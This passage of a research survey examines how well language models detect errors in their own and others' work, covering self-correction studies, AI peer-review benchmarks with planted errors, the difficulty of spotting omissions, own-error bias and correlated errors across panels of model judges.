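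Some of the gains were large, but at least one looks unfair by the survey's standard. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, but Tie and colleagues had measured the same model at 81.6% on a sample of that test without any correction. Revision probably made up for a poor first attempt. Microsoft's reasoning model Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which started at 92.5%, corrected 27 wrong answers but made 31 correct ones wrong.

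Zhang's tests include no leading commercial models. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested one, Gemini 3 Pro, and found that self-correction raised its scores on logic and reasoning problems by one to three points. Weaker models often gained more, depending on the task.

Reasoning models may do their useful checking before they answer, which would explain the small gains, but even those checks change little once the model has reached a candidate answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) marked every point at which eight reasoning models reached a candidate answer while solving mathematics problems. More than 90% of the later passages ended with the same answer or another correct one. The text after the first candidate made up between 17% and 48% of the total length but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.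 This small rise is stronger evidence that the later checks change little than the frequent confirmation is, because many of the first candidates were correct and deserved to be confirmed.

The researchers then trained two ordinary models on examples of reasoning that contained different amounts of rechecking. The versions trained on the most rechecking scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the least, almost entirely because their first answers were better. The rechecking in the training data had taught the models to solve problems rather than to catch their mistakes afterwards. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, whose checks after answering corrected only five failed answers, all by changing the format.

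Correctly telling a model that it has made an error may not be enough for it to fix the error. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to invent trick questions that were not copies of known ones. Three language-model graders identified the failures, and each model then had to explain what had gone wrong and try again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but in 81% of the failures that the researchers could classify, the retry repeated the same kind of fault. The models were reliably told that something was wrong, but they still had to work out what it was, which was the difficult step according to the survey.

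### Results against the view

The clearest counterexample comes from mathematical proof. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) had one model write, check and revise solutions to that year's International Mathematical Olympiad without web search, code or any other tools. The checker examined each solution step by step and classified the problems it reported as critical errors or gaps in justification. An optional further call reviewed the reported problems and removed mistaken ones. The model then revised the solution, which the system accepted only after it passed the check five times in a row.

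The procedure solved five of the six problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. When the same models wrote 32 solutions to each problem and chose the best themselves, they scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% respectively. That is a fairly strong baseline, although the two methods may have used different amounts of computing. MathArena, an outside evaluator, scored the procedure with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 94.5% on a university competition, compared with 57.7% for the model alone.

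Part of the gain came from letting Gemini reason for longer. It could use at most 32,768 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per call and almost always used them all on the first attempt, so a second call let it continue the work as well as check it. Huang and Yang report that the checker rarely missed critical errors, but they did not measure its miss rate.

A checker can reject most of what its own model writes. In *QED*, a system for writing proofs, a checker running on GPT-5.5 accepted only 17 of 214 candidate proofs written by the same model. The checker was hardly repeating the writer's judgement, though these figures don't show how many of its verdicts were right.

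The checking procedure still matters with the strongest models of late 2026. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes a number theory manuscript that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra reviewed over 12 rounds without finding an error. OSVerify, a system in which one agent proposes errors and another tests each proposal, found one while running on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports that OSVerify also found mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had missed in 11 of the company's preprints, and experts later confirmed them. These results suggest that a plain request to review can leave much of a model's ability unused, but they are weak evidence about typical closed-book rates, because they are selected cases from the system's developers and an agent may have more to work with than the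 text.

The broad claim of 2023, that language models cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, is therefore no longer true. A narrower version has held up better: simply asking a strong model to reconsider helps little, and on easy questions it often makes the answers worse. Self-correction should still be tested without answer keys, with a good first prompt, and against alternatives that use the same amount of computation. Some of the gains reported since 2023 would disappear under those conditions. The successes in mathematics do not contradict the information bound, because they concern proofs, where the definitions and the written argument can be enough to expose a mistake. None of them required the checker to supply a fact missing from its training.

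## The view that it depends on what would expose the error

The first two views concern whether the checker judges better than it writes and whether it can know more than the writer did. The third view is that catching an error depends on what evidence would reveal it. If that evidence exists only in a document the checker cannot open, more careful reading will not help. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) reach a version of this view in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. After testing twelve review systems, they conclude that tools help when they contribute something the model cannot supply on its own.

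Sorting errors by the evidence that would expose them gives four kinds, which could all occur in the battery report.

| Kind of error | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction within the text | The summary says that a process recovers 92% of the lithium, and the results table says 29% | Comparing the two passages |
| Faulty step that a reader can recompute | The report gives 8% of 12,000 tonnes as 1,960 tonnes | Redoing the sum, which gives 960 |
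| Omission | A cost comparison leaves out transport for one of two processes | The writer's source notes, or knowing what such a comparison should include |
| False statement about the world | The report cites an article that does not exist | The journal's index, or the checker's memory of it |

A checker can detect a contradiction or a faulty sum from the task and the text alone, without any knowledge of batteries. A contradiction does not show which figure is right, so the checker may be able to flag it but not repair it. Whether it can detect the invented article depends on what it learned in training. Omissions fall in between, because a checker that has the source notes can compare them with the report, while one without them needs knowledge of what such a report usually includes.

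The kind of error also depends on the surrounding text. If the writer deleted the results table, the 92% in the summary would no longer contradict anything, and only outside knowledge could expose it.

### Self-correction task by task

Stav and colleagues found the small gains for Gemini 3 Pro in a larger experiment on whether the value of self-correction depends on the task. Five models answered questions, reviewed their answers and revised them without tools or outside feedback. One task, SAT, was a logic puzzle like the 3-SAT problems that Saunders and colleagues used. BBEH contains difficult reasoning problems. HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) contains expert-level questions, of which the experiment used only the multiple-choice ones without images. The models also played three word games. This table gives the percentage of correct answers, or the score for Hangman, before and after revision.

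| Task | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 34.6 → 65.0 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 60.7 → 82.9 | 97.0 → 100 |
| BBEH, open answers | 17.0 → 25.7 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
| HLE | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 34.2 → 35.4 |
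| Hangman | 34.2 → 35.8 | 42.9 → 43.8 | 42.5 → 51.7 | 46.7 → 48.8 | 55.8 → 58.3 |

(The last column is Gemini 3 Pro for SAT and BBEH, and Gemini 2.5 Pro for HLE and Hangman.)

On SAT, where a model can test its answer against each condition, revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems.

HLE offers no such test, and the modest gains there hide many changed answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 first answered 11% of the questions correctly. After revision it answered 13.5% correctly, made up of 2.5% that it had also got right the first time and 11% that it had first got wrong. Revision that loses more than three quarters of a model's correct answers is closer to answering the questions again than to detecting errors.

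In the word games, a model that takes a second look is mostly reconsidering a choice among several reasonable moves. Most scores changed little, though Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's Wordle score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 out of 1. In Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns and scored worse.

Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate each type of BBEH problem by how easily a solver could verify an answer. The five models tended to gain more from revision on the types rated easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 would be perfect agreement). A rating of how much reasoning the problem required predicted the gains almost as well, at 0.54, so the result does not separate the effect of verifiability from that of reasoning. The gains also depend on both how well the models checked their answers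 and how well they repaired them.

### Errors planted in scientific papers

Scientific papers can contain all four kinds of error, and several teams have tested checkers by planting errors in them, though planted errors may differ from natural ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers, then tested general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and two commercial review products. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught the most errors, 71, and the product Reviewer3 caught the fewest, 30. Together the systems caught 93.

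All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. Litvak had removed one paper's disclosures about preregistration (publishing the analysis plan in advance) and its statement that the researchers had reported all measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would have asked whether any measures had gone unreported, but none of the systems did.

The 71% rate partly reflects how hard Litvak made the test. The models caught the first set of errors too easily, so Litvak made later ones subtler, in some cases by deleting text. Litvak also did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and Reviewer3 made 125, so some of the difference in their results may come from the number of comments.

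Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, including genomics and econometrics. The best result came from GPT-5.5 running inside OpenAIReview, a program that compares each passage of a paper with its neighbours and a running summary of the paper so far. It caught 71.6% of the errors, compared with 59.8% when GPT-5.5 reviewed the whole paper from a single prompt. Combining the errors caught by six models raised the total to 83.3%.

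| Type of planted error | GPT-5.5, single prompt | GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental design or analysis | 67.0% | 85.2% |
| False claim | 67.0% | 83.3% |
| Faulty reasoning | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Local edit to the mathematics | 45.8% | 47.3% |

The improvement fits the third view. The running summary brings together passages that are far apart, and it helped most with errors that a reader has to check against other parts of the paper. It barely helped with changed signs or subscripts, where the evidence is usually nearby.

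The low catch rate for local edits fits this view less well, because a checker should be able to find these errors by recomputing. One likely reason is that Nguyen and colleagues ran the models without their reasoning mode, which left little room to work through the algebra. Some of the planted errors were also doubtful. The researchers examined 40 of them by hand and judged 33 to be valid. The doubtful ones were mostly numerical edits and empirical claims.

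Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, tested their AI Correctness Checker. One call to GPT-5 looks for objective mistakes in a paper, and a second removes reports that seem wrong. They planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers that members of the team had co-written, and the system caught 60.0%. It caught 66.7% of mistakes in mathematics, 61.9% in tables and figures, 55.9% in the running text and 53.8% in cross-references. With only 90 mistakes in four groups, differences of this size could easily be chance. The groups are also based on where a mistake appears, not on what would expose it.

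The team then ran the system on published papers and checked 316 of its flags by hand. They confirmed 263 (83.2%), although they had chosen only papers in which the system had reported a potentially serious mistake. One confirmed flag concerned a paper that gave a dataset's size as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million. The system had no search tool, so it must have learned the correct figure in training.

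### Why the catch rates differ so much

Other studies found much lower rates, even for errors that the manuscript itself contradicts. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning manuscripts, each of which still contained evidence against its errors. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, caught 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when also told to cross-check claims against results, tables and figures.

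With the ordinary prompt, neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth when the paper's tables show it rising. Both models caught fewer errors when they were given the figures as well as the text. Half of their text-only reviews described figures they had never received, which suggests that they were producing something that looked like a review without checking the paper closely.

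Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, compared automatic reviews of the same paper with and without a flaw. A language model mapped how each paper's results supported its conclusions and main findings. It then broke one of these links, for example by changing "outperforms text-only baselines" to "outperforms all existing models", and adjusted related passages so that the paper still read naturally. The flaws had no significant effect on the reviews' scores, their tone or how much they discussed soundness.

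That test measures the average effect on a review, but a reviewer could mention a flaw without lowering the score. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, therefore checked whether reviews of 115 of these altered papers mentioned the specific error. Their own system, ProReviewer, did best and found 27% of the errors. It keeps a log of verified claims and unanswered questions, which it uses to decide which part of the paper to read next. Its catch rate was similar for altered findings (24%), results (29%) and conclusions (27%). Some errors appeared in the log but not in the final review.

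| Study | Planted errors | Lowest and highest catch rates | Tools or search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 100, psychology | 30% to 71% | General models saw only the paper; Reviewer3's methods are not public |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Four types, eight fields | 12% to 72% | None in OpenAIReview, the best system |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90, machine learning | 60% (one system) | No search |
| Alharbi | 145, machine learning | 12% with an ordinary prompt, 22% when told to cross-check | None |
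| Fang and colleagues | 115, machine learning | 2% to 27% | None outside the manuscript |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, single models | 357, astrophysics and machine learning | 11% to 81% | None |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, Claude Code and Skepthical | The same 357 | 29% to 77% | Code and access to cited papers |

Tool access cannot explain most of this variation, because nearly all of these systems worked closed-book. The choice of model matters more. Zubeldia and colleagues used the same one-sentence prompt to ask three leading models for referee reports on astrophysics papers. GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. Alharbi tested two older open-weight models, and ProReviewer runs on a model with only 8 billion parameters, so their low rates are poor estimates of what the best models of late 2026 would catch.

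Instructions matter nearly as much, because asking for a review doesn't tell the checker to find every error. When Zubeldia and colleagues replaced the one-sentence request with 978 lines of instructions, Gemini's catch rate on the astrophysics papers rose from 11.9% to 37.3% and Claude's from 36.7% to 53.3%. GPT-5.5, which had done well with the short request, gained less than one percentage point on the astrophysics papers but 17 points on machine-learning papers.

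The studies also differ in how hard their errors are to catch and in what they count as catching one. Nguyen and colleagues required the checker to quote the altered passage and identify the same error, while Fang and colleagues required the error to appear among the weaknesses in the finished review.

### Why omissions are hard to catch

The checkers in Litvak's study missed seven errors partly because they never saw the deleted text. But models struggle to find omissions even when they can see both the original and the shortened copy. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked which ones were missing. A simple program could answer perfectly by comparing the two versions.

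The best model averaged 71%, on a score that penalises both missed omissions and false reports. The best result was 96% for sequences of numbers and 87% for poems, but only 40% for changes to computer code. The researchers also tested three of the models on poems and code with lines inserted instead of removed. These models scored at least 86% on the insertions, but between 29% and 74% on omissions from the same kinds of text.

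Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate each word to others in its input. Attention can act on an inserted line but not on a missing one. When the researchers marked each gap with a placeholder, scores rose by 35.7% on average. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may score higher, but a checker in real use has no such placeholders.

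The same weakness appears in checks of clinical notes. Doctors increasingly use software to draft these notes from recorded consultations, and a second model may check them against the transcript. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, made pairs of notes that differed by one error and measured how often the checker gave the flawed note a lower score. Guessing would succeed half the time. Across eight versions of the checker, success rates ranged from 79% to 94% for added or altered statements and from 50% to 63% for omissions. Some omissions were milder because the removed facts survived elsewhere in the note, but the difference is too large to dismiss. The checkers had the information they needed, since the missing facts were in the transcript.

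Listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note helped the checkers find omissions. This replaces an open question ("Is anything missing?") with a series of specific ones ("Does the note mention the penicillin allergy?"). Better wording, voting and automatic prompt optimisation did not make the usual form of check useful for this task. One version of the listing method, which used a single prompt, caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. By the formula in the first section, passing this check cuts the odds of an omission by about a third. Another version, which checked each fact separately, caught 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%. Both versions failed when the note restated the omitted fact elsewhere.

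Omissions also weaken the argument that checking is easier than writing. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, studied lists of acceptable answers written by language models. A reviewer can object to a wrong answer on reading it, but has to think of a missing right answer, which was the writer's job. The small models they tested detected planted wrong entries six to seven times as often as planted omissions. The difference is smaller after subtracting false alarms on sound lists. The net detection rate is then 30% for wrong entries and 9% for omissions, and the 9% is not clearly different from zero.

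Without a transcript or an original version, a checker needs some other list of what the text should contain. Telling the checker to expect omissions can help. In *Critical or Compliant?*, this helped with missing reasoning steps but also produced many more false alarms.

### Does the kind of error predict the miss rate?

Within a single study, the kind of error is often a good guide to whether the checker will miss it. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) made 2,400 altered answers, 516 of which contained only harmless changes. GPT-4-Turbo scored each answer and explained its score, and the researchers counted a miss when the altered answer scored no lower than the original. The model missed 25% of reasoning errors, such as wrong sums and formulas, but 54% of factual errors and 57% of errors in long-form writing.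 The last group included spelling and grammar mistakes, so a model may not lower its score for an error even when the error is visible in the text.

Zubeldia and colleagues provide a more recent comparison. The citation errors in their study misreport what another paper found, so they are false statements about the world. A reader can check most of the numerical and mathematical errors by redoing the calculation, and the general errors include contradictions between sections. The table shows catch rates for checkers given the long instructions. Claude Code is a program that lets Claude Opus 4.7 run code and open files, and Skepthical is the researchers' own system, which must retrieve and read the cited papers.

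| Error type and field | GPT-5.5 alone | Claude Opus 4.7 alone | Claude Code | Skepthical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, astrophysics | 18% | 21% | 27% | 47% |
| Citations, machine learning | 58% | 58% | 60% | 53% |
| Numbers, astrophysics | 80% | 79% | 91% | 80% |
| Numbers, machine learning | 91% | 84% | 87% | 91% |
| Mathematics, astrophysics | 76% | 55% | 71% | 74% |
| Mathematics, machine learning | 91% | 78% | 71% | 78% |
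| General, astrophysics | 73% | 58% | 56% | 82% |
| General, machine learning | 84% | 69% | 76% | 84% |

Zubeldia and colleagues ran three models closed-book with two prompts in two fields, and citation errors had the lowest catch rate in eleven of the twelve combinations. This ranking alone is weak evidence, because the researchers did not try to make subtle citation errors as hard to find as subtle numerical ones.

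Across studies, the kind of error tells us much less about what share of errors a checker will catch. GPT-5.5 caught 76% to 91% of the mathematical errors in the table but only 46% of Nguyen and colleagues' local edits when it reviewed the paper in one pass. Alharbi's models missed most errors that the manuscripts contradicted, while GPT-5.5 caught most of the general errors here. A weak set-up can do worse on an easy kind of error than a strong one does on a hard kind. With the one-sentence prompt, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 13% of the numerical errors in astrophysics, while GPT-5.5 caught 58% of the citation errors in machine learning.

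A better test of the third view keeps the errors fixed and changes the evidence available to the checker. When Doddapaneni and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo a correct reference answer, its miss rate on factual errors fell from 54% to 11%. For this comparison, a miss meant giving the faulty answer a perfect score, so the two figures are not exactly equivalent. In astrophysics, Claude's catch rate rose by 12 points for numerical errors and 16 points for mathematical errors when it could run code. These are the kinds of error a script can check.

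Claude Code could also have downloaded the cited papers, but it never did. Skepthical had to read them, and it caught 20 percentage points more of the citation errors in astrophysics. Some of that lead could come from Skepthical's use of models from three companies. It had no such lead on citations in machine learning, and Zubeldia and colleagues give two reasons why the models needed the papers less there. General knowledge of the field was enough to expose 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics, and the models also seemed to know the machine-learning literature better. The same kind of error was therefore much easier to catch without looking anything up when the checker knew the field well.

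The kind of error also affects how far a person can trust a flag. On the unaltered papers, the leading systems' flags about mathematics were clearly false 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% of the time in machine learning, compared with 3% for flags about general issues. A checker may therefore catch most mathematical errors but also raise many false flags about the mathematics.

An overall catch rate therefore depends on the mix of errors in the test, and many tests leave out errors that need outside evidence to catch. Alharbi removed the reference lists from the manuscripts, and Fang and colleagues tested only flaws in a paper's internal logic. *SciReview*, a 2026 benchmark in which experts plant conceptual errors in research texts, excludes simple lookup mistakes and unsupported falsehoods. None of these tests would have counted the invented article in the battery report, so a checker's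 score on them is weak evidence of whether it would have caught that error.

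## Whether checkers miss the errors that writers make

Most of the catch rates in the previous section come from planted errors. In practice, a checker reviews errors that a language model made on its own, and because the checker is also a language model, it may be prone to the same ones. How much the writer's and checker's errors overlap matters more than the checker's average accuracy.

Suppose a writer and a checker each answer 80% of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly, with four options per question. The checker works out its own answer and flags the writer's whenever the two differ. The writer gets 200 questions wrong. If the checker's mistakes are independent of the writer's, it also gets 40 of those 200 wrong, and on about 13 of the 40 it happens to pick the same wrong option. It passes those 13, a miss rate of about 7%. If the checker is still 80% accurate but makes exactly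 the writer's mistakes, it flags nothing and passes all 200 wrong answers.

### The own-error effect in medical image questions

Jin and colleagues measured this overlap with six open-weight models that accept images and text. The models are small, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, and three are specialised for medicine. The six models answered questions from five public collections, such as which organ a scan shows or where an abnormality lies. Each model then checked its own answers in a new conversation.

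On average, the models passed 71.0% of their wrong answers. The paper's averages imply that they also passed about 81% of their right ones, so passing the check lowered the odds that an answer was wrong by only about an eighth. Errors about medical images seem especially hard to catch. In a smaller comparison, five models passed wrong answers at rates 22 to 34 percentage points higher for medical images than for general ones.

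A high acceptance rate could mean that the checkers were lenient with everyone. To test whether checkers were more likely to accept their own errors, the researchers had all six models judge 20,394 wrong answers that the six had written, without telling them which model had written each one. They adjusted for how lenient each checker was, how readily checkers accepted each writer's errors, and differences between questions. After these adjustments, the odds that a checker accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if it had written the answer itself. At the low end of that range, a checker that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% of its own. At the high end, it would accept about 90%.

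Part of this effect is a general preference for the model's own answers, right or wrong. In a separate test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models accepted their own correct answers about 10 points more often than other models' correct answers. The difference was about 18 points for wrong answers, so the preference was stronger for errors on average, although two of the six models showed the opposite pattern.

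Models usually repeated their errors even when they couldn't see their first answers. Jin and colleagues had the models answer the questions again with those answers hidden. In 79.0% of cases where the first answer was wrong, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it. In a stricter count of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8.3% of the new answers were correct. Most of these errors therefore came from how the model interpreted the image, which it did the same way the second time, and not from seeing the first answer.

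The proposed answer did have some influence. In one test, the researchers took 255 answers that Microsoft's Phi-4 had accepted and replaced each with a different answer to the same question. Phi-4 also accepted the replacement in 187 cases. Of the 255 pairs, 68 consisted of a yes and a no, and Phi-4 accepted both answers in 63 of those.

Jin and colleagues also tested what happens when a model acts on its own verdicts. Over five rounds, the model received its previous answer along with the checker's verdict and explanation, then answered again. Across the five collections, 67% to 96% of the answers that started out wrong were still wrong at the end and approved by the checker. Only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up correct. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Some of this loss may have occurred because the researchers prompted the model for "a corrected answer" whatever the verdict was.

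### A repair that makes the model look again

Jin and colleagues' fix, MirageCheck, reviews only the answers the ordinary self-check has accepted. The same model does every step, each in a new conversation.

1. The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer.
2. Given both answers but not the image, it writes a neutral question that would distinguish them. If one answer puts a shadow in the left lung and the other in the right, it might ask which side the shadow is on.
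3. Given only the image and this new question, it records what it sees.
4. Given that observation and the two answers in random order, it picks the answer that the observation supports. The original answer stands only if the model picks it.

The second answer is there only to suggest what to look for. It doesn't count against the first, since it could easily be wrong too.

MirageCheck accepted 14.6 percentage points fewer wrong answers than the best competing method, in which the model describes the relevant parts of the image before it sees the proposed answer. The difference is 19.4 points in another set of averages in the paper. MirageCheck accepted 45% of wrong answers, compared with 71% for the ordinary self-check, but its false alarm rate was higher, at 36% compared with about 19%. Passing MirageCheck multiplied the odds that an answer was wrong by about 0.69, compared with 0.87 for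 the self-check. This is an improvement, but a reader would still receive many wrong answers.

Strictness alone doesn't explain the gain. When the researchers overturned the same number of acceptances at random on one collection, the balance between missed errors and false alarms got worse. Extra computation doesn't explain the gain either. MirageCheck needed about nine calls per answer, but on two of the collections it accepted 56% of wrong answers, while a majority vote among nine ordinary self-checks accepted 76%. In the five-round loop, MirageCheck kept accuracy at about its starting level, so it prevented the damage without adding many corrections.

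The method works by getting the model to use evidence already in the image, so it would not help with the invented article in the battery report.

### Checks between different models

Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in text. They had 37 open-weight models solve and check problems in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. Keeping only the answers the checker accepted raised the share of correct answers most when the writer and checker came from different model families, and least when models checked their own work. Checkers also accepted more of the writer's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar.

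The weakness of these comparisons is that a strong model would catch more errors by a weaker writer from another family than its own, even if it had no tendency to favour its own work. Its own errors occur on questions it finds hard, while the weaker writer also gets easy questions wrong. In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked their own and each other's mathematics, and all three found errors most easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them. Gemini had its lowest catch rate on its own work, as the own-error effect would predict.

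Checkers sometimes catch the errors that models make. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on code for digital circuits. The test contained 114 pairs of modules, each with one correct and one faulty module written to the same specification. A Qwen coding model made the error naturally in 97 pairs, and an engineer planted it in the other 17. The checker saw the specification and one module but could not run the code.

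Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the faults. They differed much more in how many correct modules they wrongly flagged, from 2% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 59% for GPT-4.1. Because GPT-4.1 raised so many false alarms, its low miss rate is weak evidence that it can tell faulty modules from correct ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 missed only 3.5% of the faults while raising very few false alarms, which is far better than any result in Jin and colleagues' study.

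Two features of the test help explain the difference. The specification and code together contained what a checker needed to find the fault. None of the 12 checkers was a Qwen model, so no model checked its own work, and most of the checkers were newer than the writers. Even so, natural errors were harder to catch than planted ones. On 42 designs with both kinds, the checkers missed 28 of 504 natural errors and 9 of 504 planted ones.

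### How many independent checkers a panel is worth

If a model tends to miss its own errors, using several models from different companies may help, but only if their errors differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do on more than 350 models, mostly using public records of their answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On another, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

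In the example at the start of this section, a 60% agreement rate would raise the number of missed errors from 13 to 24, even if the two models did not tend to get the same questions wrong. But random choice is a low baseline, because people and models both find some wrong options more tempting than others. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

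Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key to grade other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because the grader marked shared mistakes as correct. The effect was often larger for models from the grader's own company.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how this overlap affects a panel of models. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority label served as the reference. Kohli then measured the correlation between the errors of every two models, where 0 means the errors were unrelated and 1 means the models erred on exactly the same items. The average was 0.391.

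The effective number of checkers follows from a standard formula in survey statistics. Averaging *k* independent verdicts divides the variance of a single verdict by *k*. If every two verdicts have a correlation of φ, averaging leaves a larger variance, equal to that of a single verdict multiplied by (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)/*k*. The effective number is how many independent checkers would give the same variance:

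$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\varphi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

As *k* grows, this number approaches 1/φ. At a correlation of φ = 0.391, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

The panel's majority vote was correct on 72.0% of the items, and its best single member was correct on 71.8%. In a simulation where the same models erred independently, the vote was correct on 94%. On two similar datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, though identifying that model would have required reference labels. Even when all nine models agreed, as they did on 319 items, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

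Using models from different developers helped little. The average correlation was 0.39 between models from different families and 0.44 between models from the same family. The two most correlated models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli asked the models to reason before answering, the average correlation rose to 0.456 and the effective number fell to 1.94.

Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on these datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The human figure is rough. Kohli drew ten labels at random for each item, so the estimate ignores any habits an annotator carries from one item to the next. The same annotators' labels also determined which answer counted as correct.

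Some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, 36 of which came from the third of the sample where people disagreed most. But ambiguity does not explain all of the overlap, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

More recent models show a similar overlap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors in rating essays, conversations and other texts, three language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96.0% of the time, compared with an expected 50.3% if their errors were independent. Human raters had disagreed on most of these items, so some of the apparent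 errors may reflect rating conventions that nobody had explained to the models.

### Voting and pooling

These results are compatible with the evidence that several reviewers together catch far more errors than any one of them, as in Litvak's study, where they caught 93 of 100 planted errors. The two studies combined their models differently. Kohli's panel voted, so an error shared by most of the models decided the result. Litvak pooled the reviewers' findings, so an error counted as caught if any one of them reported it. Pooling also adds up the reviewers' false alarms.

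Suppose three checkers review 1,000 claims, 100 of which are wrong. Each checker catches 40% of the wrong claims and flags 10% of the correct ones. The table compares independent checkers with checkers whose verdicts correlate at 0.4, close to Kohli's average. To produce that correlation, the three act as a single checker on 40% of the claims and judge the rest independently.

| Method | Errors caught | False alarms | Flags that are real |
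|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 40 | 90 | 31% |
| Vote, independent | 35 | 25 | 58% |
| Vote, correlated | 37 | 51 | 42% |
| Pooling, independent | 78 | 244 | 24% |
| Pooling, correlated | 63 | 182 | 26% |

Majority voting removes false alarms but catches slightly fewer errors than one checker does. Each checker misses more errors than it catches, so the majority usually misses them too, and a larger panel makes this worse. With nine independent checkers, a majority vote would catch only 27% of the errors. Flagging every claim that at least one of the nine flags would catch 99%, but it would also flag 61% of the correct claims.

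When checkers are correlated, voting produces twice as many false alarms and pooling catches 63 errors instead of 78. But pooling correlated checkers still catches many more errors than using one checker alone. A panel can therefore be useful for finding errors even if it is nearly useless for voting, provided that someone can deal with the false alarms.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured the benefit of combining two models' reviews, using the 150 planted errors from the earlier Cross-Context Review experiment. Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the documents, found 56 of the errors in a fresh session, and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both models found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 (56.7%), compared with 64 (42.7%) for two reviews by Claude. If the two models' findings had been independent, they would have shared only about 24 errors and found about 96 in total.

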